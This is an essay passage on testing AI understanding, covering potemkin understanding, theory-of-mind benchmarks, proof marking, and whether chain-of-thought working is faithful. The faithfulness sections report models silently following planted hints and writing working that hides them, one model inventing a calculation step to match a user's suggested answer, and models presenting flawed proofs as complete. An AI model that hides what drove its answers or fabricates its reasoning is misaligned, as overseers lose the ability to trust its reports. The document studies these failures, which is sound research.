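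Mancoridis and colleagues say that a model like this has *potemkin understanding*, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. They call each case it gets wrong, such as 27, a *potemkin*.

They state that keystones are a valid test for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary, because the models' interpretations only need to be a subset of the human ones. In that case, a model that passes the keystone questions has a human interpretation that agrees with the correct one on all of them, and by definition the correct interpretation is the only human one that does. For example, the test would work for models if their only mistake were thinking that 1 is prime.

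Even a non-human misconception doesn't make the test invalid if the keystone questions reveal it. For example, a model that classified both 1 and 27 as prime would get the question about 1 wrong. The test is invalid only if some wrong interpretation gives the right answer to every keystone question, and experiments are needed to find out whether models have such interpretations.

The theory does not allow for slips. Someone who understands primes but carelessly says that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) would count as having the wrong interpretation. In practice, researchers can only measure how often a candidate errs, then judge whether that is too often for someone who understands the concept.

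### Can models use the concepts they define?

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones because we trust that people who can clearly define a haiku know what one is. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and eleven were psychological biases. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% correct.

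A model that had defined a concept correctly then had to use it in three tasks. In the classification task, the model decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. In the generation task, it wrote an instance that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, it changed an example to make it an instance or stop it from being one, such as by completing a haiku with a missing part.

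The failure rates were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification questions were yes-or-no, so a guesser would get half of them wrong. The researchers doubled the share of wrong answers so that guessing would score 1, which means the models got about 27% of the classifications wrong. The other two rates are ordinary shares of wrong answers. At least one critic has halved all three, but according to the paper, the doubling applies only to classification.

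These results make a correct definition very weak evidence that a model understands the concept. Suppose the models understood the concept in half of the 224 cases and defined it correctly in all of those. To give correct definitions in 94.2% of all cases, they would also have had to define the concept correctly in 88.4% of the cases where they did not understand it. A correct definition would then multiply the odds of understanding by only 1.13.

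GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but when it had to write in one, it produced words that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly judged that they did not rhyme, so missing information about how the words sounded does not fully explain the failure.

Other failures may have little to do with the concept. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory but only 18% of those on psychological biases. One of the game theory tasks asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes (those where no player could do better without another doing worse). A model, like many economics students working without paper, could know what Pareto optimal means and still fail to build such a table.

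The answer key for the psychological biases is also open to dispute. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and counted the majority verdict of three psychologists as correct. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about 41% of these examples, compared with 9% in game theory. The psychologists had a definition of each bias, while the models were apparently given only its name. Whether the writer of a post shows "naive cynicism" is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable.

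Most examiners would also ask for more than a single definition. In a further analysis, Mancoridis and colleagues added correct classifications to the keystone set and found that models that passed this longer test did only modestly better afterwards. But they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. A candidate who gets 90% of such questions right would answer all ten correctly only about 35% of the time.

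### People who can state a law without understanding it

The experiment's biggest gap is that nobody gave the tasks to people. To answer the worry that the tasks were too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues show examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. But they selected the examples for this purpose, so the examples can't show how often people fail. We don't know how many people who can define an enthymeme (an argument with an unstated premise) could write one about gratitude that begins with the letter M.

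Physics education provides good evidence that people can state something correctly without understanding it. Hestenes (1998), in *Who needs Physics Education Research!?*, reports that nearly 80% of the students in a typical university course could state Newton's third law at the start, but Force Concept Inventory results showed that less than 15% fully understood it at the end.

Hestenes does not say how many of the students who could state the law also fully understood it. If those who could state it at the start could still do so at the end, the two figures imply that at least 65% of the class could state the law without fully understanding it, and that at most 19% of those who could state it fully understood it (15 ÷ 80). He explains that students in examinations often respond to the form of technical language instead of its meaning, so he and his colleagues tried to keep such language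 out of the inventory.

More advanced students have the same problem. When Hestenes and colleagues interviewed 16 graduate students for the 1992 paper on the inventory, only two understood why fluids push objects upwards. A third of the others could state Archimedes' principle, that the upward force equals the weight of the displaced fluid, but did not know that the force comes from differences in pressure. Pressure increases with depth, so water pushes harder on the bottom of a submerged object than on the top.

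Some people do use the definitions they give. *Concept Image*, an essay on teaching calculus, describes a 1981 study by David Tall and Shlomo Vinner in which four students gave a correct formal definition of a concept and three of them then used it to solve problems. Four students is a tiny sample, but the contrast with Newton's third law suggests that the value of a definition depends on the concept. A formal definition in calculus is difficult to memorise and gives a procedure to follow, whereas Newton's third law is a familiar slogan, and most students have strong intuitions against it.

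So definitions are not keystones for people either, at least in physics. Hestenes's students also explained a concept correctly and then failed to use it, which undercuts the claim by Mancoridis and colleagues that no human would do this. The students' mistakes were different in kind, though, because most came from a known misconception about which object pushes harder, and a teacher could have predicted them. No comparable misconception would lead a candidate to explain a rhyme scheme, break it and then notice that the words don't rhyme. A person might do this through carelessness, and only testing people on the same tasks could show whether models do it more often.

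### How often does a model disagree with itself?

Two further tests by Mancoridis and colleagues compare a model's answers with each other, so the results don't depend on whether a correct definition proves understanding. In the first, nine models each wrote five true and five false examples of every concept. The researchers then showed each model its own examples in separate queries and asked whether each was an instance of the concept. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases (the paper doubles this to 0.22). GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so in less than 2%.

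The researchers conclude that models have conflicting ideas of the same concept. This may be true of GPT-4o, but it can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only 2% of cases and still failed 52% of the editing tasks. It may have consistently applied a wrong idea, like a pupil with a subtraction bug, or its own examples may have been easier than the researchers' tasks.

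The second test is automated. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. If it is right, it writes five related questions, answers them, and marks its own answers. To detect a model that marks everything as correct, the researchers also have it add a subtle error to an answer and mark that version. The marks differed from the expected ones in about 31% of cases, which the researchers double to 0.62.

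Mancoridis and colleagues describe this figure as a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. They argue that when a model marks its own answer wrong, it misunderstood the concept either when answering, if the answer was wrong, or when marking, if the answer was right. The figure leaves out wrong answers that the model marks as right, so the true rate should be higher.

If the question has a definite answer, the argument shows that something went wrong each time, but not that the model misunderstood the concept. The marking instructions allow credit only if the answer and all its reasoning are completely correct, so a strict marker might reject a good answer because of a minor flaw. The count also rises when the model tries to add an error but fails, and the marker correctly approves the result.

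The figure is not a lower bound on wrong answers either, because a model can make mistakes both in answering and in marking. Suppose it answers 10% of questions wrongly and independently makes a mistake in 10% of its marking. It will correctly mark 9% of all answers wrong and mistakenly mark another 9% wrong. The measured rate of disagreement would be 18%, almost twice the true share of wrong answers.

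In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), researchers altered definitions of software terms and asked models to judge them. Every model missed 69 of the altered definitions. One described a mode of operation in which "the interaction resembles a human dialog" but omitted that the interaction is between a user and the system. The paper acknowledges that people would also find such omissions hard to spot. In 78 cases, both models with extended reasoning accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected. The paper suggests that the reasoning models filled in the missing part from background knowledge, in which case their knowledge of the term caused the error.

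The two self-marking tests also give different results for the same models. For o3-mini, the share of contradictions was under 2% in the first test and 33% in the second. If both tests measured how coherent a model's concepts are, the results should have been closer. The second is better read as measuring how often a model's marks differ from the expected ones under a particular set of instructions.

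### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

Much stronger models have replaced those in the potemkin experiment, but newer studies of the gap between stating knowledge and using it mostly test other skills. The most detailed studies are about *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. *SimpleToM*, a benchmark that Gu, Tafjord and colleagues published in 2024 and later updated with newer models, distinguishes *explicit* theory of mind (recognising what someone knows) from *applied* theory of mind (using this to predict or judge what they do).

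The benchmark has 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer three questions: whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. The researchers kept a story only if three people agreed that it worked as intended. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

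| Correct answers | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three kinds of question more consistently, so their study has some of the human evidence that the potemkin experiment lacks. GPT-4o's score of 15% is also far below what guessing would produce. When asked whether Mary acted reasonably, it usually answered as if she knew about the mould. Examiners look for this kind of consistent wrong answer in pupils.

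The design makes the first and last columns less trustworthy than the middle one. The person in the story is always unaware of the key fact, so the right answer is always "no" to the first question and "reasonable" to the last. A model that tends to give negative answers would do very well on the first and very badly on the last, even with no theory of mind. "Reasonable" is also ambiguous, since buying mouldy chips is a bad idea whatever Mary knows. The middle question, about what she will do, avoids both problems by offering a choice between two actions. GPT-5 got that question wrong more than a third of the time.

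### How far can help close the gap?

Gick and Holyoak's students often failed to use a story they remembered until someone told them it might help. Gu and colleagues gave models a similar hint by reminding them, in the next question, of their own answer about what the person knew. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging it. GPT-4o improved from 49.5% to 82.8% on predicting behaviour but reached only 42.2% on judging it. Telling the models to think step by step helped less. In one story, a neighbour sees a woman carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering that he couldn't see the snake.

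Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, investigated whether such failures come from a missing ability or from knowledge the model has but does not use. They tested three open models on SimpleToM and three other benchmarks. On SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B recognised what the person knew in 99.4% of stories but predicted their behaviour correctly in only 28.9%. A reminder raised the accuracy of its behaviour predictions to 63.2%. When the researchers also briefly trained the model on an answered question from the same kind of scenario, resetting it afterwards, accuracy reached 69.7%.

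Putting an answered question in the prompt, without any training, worked nearly as well for behaviour (66.0%), but Llama's accuracy on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had led the model to apply what it knew about other people's beliefs, both scores should have risen. The example may instead have taught the model something about one type of question. Saxena and colleagues accept that an improvement shows the ordinary score underestimated what the model can achieve, but they don't accept that it shows the model had all the necessary knowledge from the start.

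The size of the gap also depends on the test. On OpenToM, a benchmark with longer stories, the three models' gaps ranged from slightly below zero to 8.5 percentage points. On DynToM, which tracks how people's mental states change, one model scored 7 points higher on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. Even when the researchers supplied a table of everyone's mental states for DynToM, the best of the three models got only 42.2% right, so the models must have had trouble with the reasoning itself.

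The size of the gap also depends on how the questions are asked. In Gu and colleagues' results for SimpleToM, the same Llama model scored 88.1% on awareness and 38.5% on behaviour, a gap of about 50 points. Saxena and colleagues found a gap of about 70 points. An examiner should therefore not treat the size of a gap as a fixed property of a model.

### Describing a procedure and carrying it out

Researchers call a similar problem in decisions and calculations the *knowing-doing gap*. *PaperGuide* (2026) measures it with a game in which a model calculates a score for each of three options and then picks one. The scores determine which option is best. Even when Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, correctly identified the best option, it picked that option only 41.6% of the time. Training the model to read research papers more efficiently raised this to 50.3%.

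*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) reports an even wider gap in a game where sellers choose where to locate in a market. GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried it out in only one of 135. GPT-5-mini did better, and in one version of the game it described and carried out the right strategy equally often, each in 25.9% of cases. The paper says this closed the gap, but its table also gives a figure of 14.8% for that version, apparently the share of cases where the model described the right strategy and then did something else. The totals can match if the model also acts correctly in cases where its description was wrong. An examiner therefore has to compare the explanation and the action case by case.

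Models can also fail to follow a rule stated in the prompt. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could tell if all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One version of the prompt gave a complete method: assume the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as they got longer. People can lose their place in a long list too, and we don't conclude from this that they don't know what "all" means.

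*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that the problem is built into language models because they learn to describe procedures and to carry them out along separate pathways, and training them to predict the next fragment of text gives them no way to connect the two. The evidence does not support such a general limit. A simple reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on predicting behaviour to 96.9%, so what a model has stated can guide its next answer.

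Tools can also help a model use a concept it can explain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a model may write a correct algorithm and then make mistakes when it works through the steps itself. These mistakes disappear if the model has a program run the algorithm. Whether an examiner should allow this depends on what the exam is meant to measure. A model that writes and runs a correct test for primes can classify 27, which is arguably a legitimate use of the concept. But the unaided result is more relevant if the examiner wants to know whether the model will use the concept correctly in ordinary conversation, where it may not run any program.

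Models can also use a concept better than they can explain it. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) finds that models do better on grammar when researchers test it indirectly than when they ask for an explicit judgement. Native speakers, too, often use rules that they could not state. In the languages with the most training text, the difference shrank from 22.8 percentage points to 3.8 as models got larger. Testing only explicit judgements would have underestimated how much grammar the smaller models could use.

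## Does written working show how an answer was reached?

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes gets 1/4, which is the right answer, but the method is wrong. The same method turns 16/65 into 1/5, which is incorrect. An examiner who saw only the 1/4 would give it full marks. Many mathematics exams therefore ask candidates to show their working, the steps they write down on the way to an answer, and give separate marks for it.

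Working lets an examiner check whether the steps are valid. It also suggests how the candidate reached the answer, and so what the candidate would do with another fraction, such as 16/65. A teacher can usually learn both from the same page, because a pupil who writes out steps has normally followed them. A language model can write valid steps that had little to do with its answer, so an examiner needs separate evidence about whether the steps are valid and how the model reached its answer. Researchers often call a model's working its *chain of thought*, and *reasoning models* are those trained to write a lot of it before answering.

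### Marking proofs instead of answers

By early 2025, reasoning models did about as well as top human contestants in competitions such as the AIME, an American contest that marks only the final number. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven of these models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for full proofs. Each model attempted every problem four times. Four experts, who had all been in a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one, marked the solutions. Two of them marked each solution out of seven, so the maximum total for the six problems was 42.

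The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points, and seven of the eleven models averaged 2 or less. Three of the four highest scorers came out after the problems did, so it is harder to rule out that they had seen the problems in training. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 10.3.

One of the problems, about Pascal's triangle, shows how much an answer can leave out. Candidates must find every power k for which the k-th powers of the numbers in each row average to a whole number. Row 2, for example, contains 1, 2 and 1. These numbers average 4/3, but their squares average (1 + 4 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2. This row rules out all odd powers, and a candidate who tries a few more rows will probably guess that all even powers work. The guess is correct, but proving it for every row is most of the task. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem. One model, QwQ,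 worked out that all even powers work, but gave only 2 as its boxed final answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this error to training in which an automatic procedure rewards a single boxed answer.

The most common fault was flawed logic, including steps with no justification. Some models, especially o3-mini, called crucial steps trivial and skipped them. Models also noticed patterns in small cases and asserted that the patterns always held. They made fewer mistakes in algebra. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their attempts as complete proofs.

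These scores do not show that the models reached their correct AIME answers by bad methods, because USAMO problems are also harder. Examiners would have to mark the models' working on the AIME problems to find out whether they did.

Since expert marking is slow, Petrov and colleagues also tried three models as markers, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. The table shows some of the average totals, out of 42.

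| Marker | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by QwQ | Proofs by o1-pro | Proofs by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| o4-mini | 13.8 | 7.1 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| o3-mini | 19.6 | 23.8 | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 17.1 |

Two of the markers, o3-mini and Claude 3.7, barely distinguished the best proofs from nearly worthless ones. The marks from o4-mini were closer to the experts', but they were biased towards models from OpenAI, which developed o4-mini.

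### From olympiad medals to machine-checked proofs

Models improved quickly. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2025) says the organisers officially marked its entry. The IMO's president, quoted in Dawn, said the markers found most of Google's solutions easy to follow. A year later, The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reported perfect scores for models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. The companies received the problems after the contestants sat the exam.

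Strict marking of the arguments no longer lowers scores as it did in early 2025. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports five models' results on the 2026 IMO problems under a rule that gave seven points for a complete argument and none if any essential step lacked a proof. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. Less advanced models did not solve Problem 3 in any of 18 runs.

Automatic marking is still less reliable than this progress suggests. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that entered the same olympiad and scored 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. Its developers' model markers gave credit to its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, but the official markers gave each proof one point out of seven. The system submitted only proofs that a panel of model markers had accepted. Selecting from many attempts in this way makes such mistakes more likely to survive, because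 any flawed proofs that remain are ones whose flaws the markers missed.

A test can avoid this difficulty by asking for something impossible. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ask models to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so nobody has to find the mistake in it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses to one set of these statements. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said it could not prove it in the other 91. This is a large change from the models of early 2025. But the scoring gives two marks out of three for admitting failure, so a model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%, and no open model scored higher.

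The surest way to check a proof is to have the model write it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In Dekoninck and colleagues' September 2026 tests, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right final answer to 91.5% of research-level questions but completed only 35.8% of the Lean proofs. The two sets contained different problems, and writing Lean is a separate skill, so the gap does not show how many of the right answers lacked a good argument.

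A proof that passes the checker is valid however the model arrived at it. Mathematicians, too, are not faulted for publishing proofs that leave out the guesses and dead ends behind them. If the construct is the ability to prove theorems, a valid proof is direct evidence of it. But an examiner who wants to predict what a candidate will do with 16/65 also needs to know whether the candidate used the written steps to get the answer. Researchers call working *faithful* when it reflects the process that produced the answer.

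### Do models mention the hints they follow?

A pupil who copies an answer from a neighbour can still write convincing working for it. Researchers test whether models do something similar by asking a multiple-choice question twice, once on its own and once with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its working mentions the hint.

Anthropic ran the best-known study of this kind in 2025, with six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young (2026). Young's paper, *Lie to Me*, repeats the experiment on 12 open models with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts. In these cases, the rate at which the working acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9%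 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not consistently acknowledge hints more often.

Young used two automatic markers to judge the responses. One, the model Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the working depended on the hint. The other first searched for telltale phrases, such as a mention of the professor, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. It passed only the responses without a match to a panel of models.

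| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data label gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic marking system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
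| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. Models apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but often without presenting the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. An examiner has to decide whether a mention is enough before interpreting the rate.

The rate for DeepSeek-R1 has varied just as widely. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. In Young's study, the rate was 74.8% as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. Young suggests that the difference from Anthropic's 39% is due to more explicit hints, a changed version of the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Some of the switches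 may also have been unrelated to the hint. A model that is unsure between two options can switch its answer after any small change in the prompt, and it would then have no influence from the hint to report.

The short justification that comes with an answer is a poor substitute for the full working. In a cruder keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of the final answers they gave the user. He concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may just have been brief, since the prompt asked them to select one answer.

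Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful working also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for it in ordinary yes-or-no questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to a question and its reverse, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first. Reasoning models did this less than others, but still did it.

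No standard measure of faithfulness exists for the newest models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results, but they measure faithfulness differently, so an examiner cannot directly compare their figures.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint tests compare a model's working with its behaviour, but researchers can sometimes also compare the working with the computation inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built a simplified copy of the model from *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that often match a recognisable idea, such as "this number ends in 9". They traced which features activated which others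 as the model produced an answer. To test the result, they suppressed features in the original model and checked whether its output changed as predicted.

When the model added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

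Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but training shapes how it adds separately, so the explanation need not match the method. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, traced addition in three other models and found another unfamiliar method. These models represent numbers as points on a spiral and add them somewhat like moving the hand of a clock, where nine hours after six o'clock is three o'clock.

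An unusual method can still be a good one. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding 6 and 9 also helped the model predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which came out in 1995, 36 years after 1959. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model was applying the same arithmetic to a task that does not look like a sum, which an examiner would normally count in its favour. The examiner could not have learned this from the model's description of the school method.

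The model described its method for the sum only after giving its answer. Working written before an answer can affect that answer, because a model predicts each new fragment from all the text so far, including its own steps. For one problem, the researchers found that the model did compute the square root in its working. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not compute directly, and the user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, in a line that looks like an ordinary step in a calculation. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, this working changed to match it, but the square root in the first problem stayed the same whatever the user suggested.

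Tracing is far from a routine examination method. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. Even in those, they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. In the cosine problem, they also began with a good idea of what they might find, which an examiner facing an unfamiliar answer would not have.

### People misreport their methods too

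In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people are often wrong about what influenced them. In one of their own experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly all said no.

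Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an experiment by Norman Maier that closely resembles the hint tests. People had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. Maier gave a hint by brushing against a cord so that it moved, and many people then solved the problem within a minute. Fewer than a third of them reported that the hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. This is similar to the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though a moving cord is easier to overlook than a sentence in the question.

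Written working does not always show how people reached an answer either. It is more reliable in the classroom because teachers ask mostly about procedures that pupils carry out deliberately on paper, and they know which methods the class has learned. A teacher who reads "carry the 1" can be fairly confident that the pupil did so, whereas a model may write the same words after using a method that no teacher has taught.

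### Editing the working and passing it on

An examiner can also edit a model's working partway through a calculation, which a teacher cannot do with a pupil's. Suppose a model adding 36 and 59 has written that 6 + 9 = 15. The examiner changes the 15 to 14 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 94, it has used the written step. If it still answers 95, it may not have used the step, or it may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down.

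Lanham and colleagues edited the written working of Claude models in 2023 by cutting it short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. Young reports that the working's effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes similar experiments in which models often reached the same conclusion after the edits. It also cites an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside. The objection is fair. A changed answer is good evidence that the model used the text, but it does not show whether the model used it as a human reader would.

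Another possibility is to give a model a different model's working in place of its own. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tried this with five open reasoning models in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, after using a separate model to remove any explicit statement of the answer. On 100 medical calculations, this raised the rate at which models agreed from 25% to 66%, so the text evidently contained something that other models could follow.

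The models sometimes followed working that was wrong. They also agreed more often on incorrect answers, and good models did worse with poor working. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the calculations right with its own working but only 24% with that of a much smaller model. Its own working raised OpenThinker-7B from 24% to 44%. Giving one model's working to another therefore helps an examiner find out whether it contains enough to lead another reader to the answer. It cannot show that the first model reached its answer that way, since a clear explanation invented afterwards might work just as well.

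Agreement can also rise without accuracy improving. Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model further on these medical calculations and gave its working to the five models before and after the training. Their agreement rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%. When 15 researchers rated models' working in a survey, their ratings also followed agreement more closely than accuracy. This pattern is tentative because the survey covered only four sources of working. Still, it gives examiners a reason to check the steps of an argument even when readers find it clear and several models accept it.

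## What does an oral examination add, and can a model sit one?

In an oral examination, an examiner who doubts a step in the candidate's written working can ask the candidate to defend it, then follow up on the answer. From the written working alone, the examiner can only guess how the candidate would defend the step.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He pointed out that examiners already play this game with only one respondent, in the viva voce, to find out whether someone really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing was replying to Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon who had argued that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. So Turing imagined questioning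 a machine about a sonnet it had written.

The sonnet begins with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well or better. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan, which shows that it knows the metre limits the choice of words. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, so the machine has to find another reason. It says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The interrogator gets it to agree that Mr Pickwick, the jolly hero of a Dickens novel, reminds it of Christmas in a way, then argues that Christmas is a winter's day and Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison. Christmas is in winter, so the machine can't answer by denying a fact. It has to see that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

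A candidate who had memorised a commentary on the poem might manage the first reply and perhaps the second, but probably not the last. Jefferson had called artificial signs of feeling "an easy contrivance", and Turing took this to mean tricks such as playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet. He thought Jefferson would not describe answers like these that way. Turing made the conversation up, so it only illustrates what a convincing viva would look like. Other writers have quoted it so often that a language model could probably give the machine's replies from memory, so an examiner today would need a different poem.

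A pupil who has memorised one answer on a written paper has often memorised the others too, so the later answers add little evidence. Follow-up questions in a viva are harder to prepare for because they depend on the candidate's own answers. The examiner can also choose the question that best distinguishes between the remaining explanations for those answers, such as the two subtraction bugs that both give 25 for 52 − 37.

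### Benny's rules

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes a famous case of what an interview can uncover. Erlwanger met Benny, a 12-year-old American, while visiting his class to help struggling pupils, though Benny did not seem to be one of them. The class used Individually Prescribed Instruction, in which pupils worked alone through printed exercises and had to score at least 80% on a test before moving on. An aide marked the answers against a key. Benny had completed more units than most of the class, and his teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils.

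When Erlwanger asked Benny to write 2/10 as a decimal, Benny wrote 1.2. He had added 2 and 10 to get 12, then put in a decimal point. By the same method, he turned 429/100 into 5.29. He said that 4/11 was 1.5 and, when Erlwanger turned the fraction upside down, that 11/4 was also 1.5. It did not bother him that the two were equal.

Benny's answer to 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07. He explained that each number had one digit after the point, so the answer needed two. This rule works for multiplication, and Benny correctly worked out that 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 is 0.024. He had extended it to addition, much as Skemp's pupil extended it to division. He would have got full marks on a test with only multiplication questions.

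Benny did not learn from his test results that he was wrong, partly because the aide marked his work against a key that gave only one form of each answer. If the key had 1/2 and he wrote 2/4, he lost the mark, though he knew the two were equal. He concluded that his other rejected answers were also correct but in a different form. When he scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the key's answers and changed his own to fit. He agreed that this was like a game, "a wild goose chase". He also believed that fractions had "100 different kinds of rules", which some very clever man had probably spent about 50 years working out.

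Erlwanger's questions are typical of a *clinical interview*, in which the interviewer tries to find out how someone thinks. He asked Benny how he had decided on an answer, then changed the problem to see whether the same rule would produce his next answer. At this stage he did not teach Benny or hint at which answers were correct, since a pupil who can tell what the interviewer wants may supply it. An examiner can also suggest something wrong, as Turing's interrogator did, and see whether the candidate rejects it. Erlwanger reports that Benny did not change his answers or methods under pressure, which suggests that he held his rules firmly and had not made them up on the spot.

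Asking the same question in two forms was especially revealing. Erlwanger gave Benny remedial lessons over eight weeks and interviewed him again five weeks later. Benny could now write 29/10 as 2.9, but he still said that 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07. He also said that 3/10 + 4/10 was 0.7, and that both answers were right because only the first sum used decimals. He began to doubt his rule when he measured himself and a friend at 157.5 cm and 145.5 cm. He knew the heights added up to 303.0 cm, but his rule gave 30.30.

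Benny's case shows that a pupil can pass written tests for years with ideas that a few minutes of questions would expose. He is only one pupil, so we cannot infer from his case how many others with good marks had similar rules.

### Why examiners gave up vivas, and why they are returning

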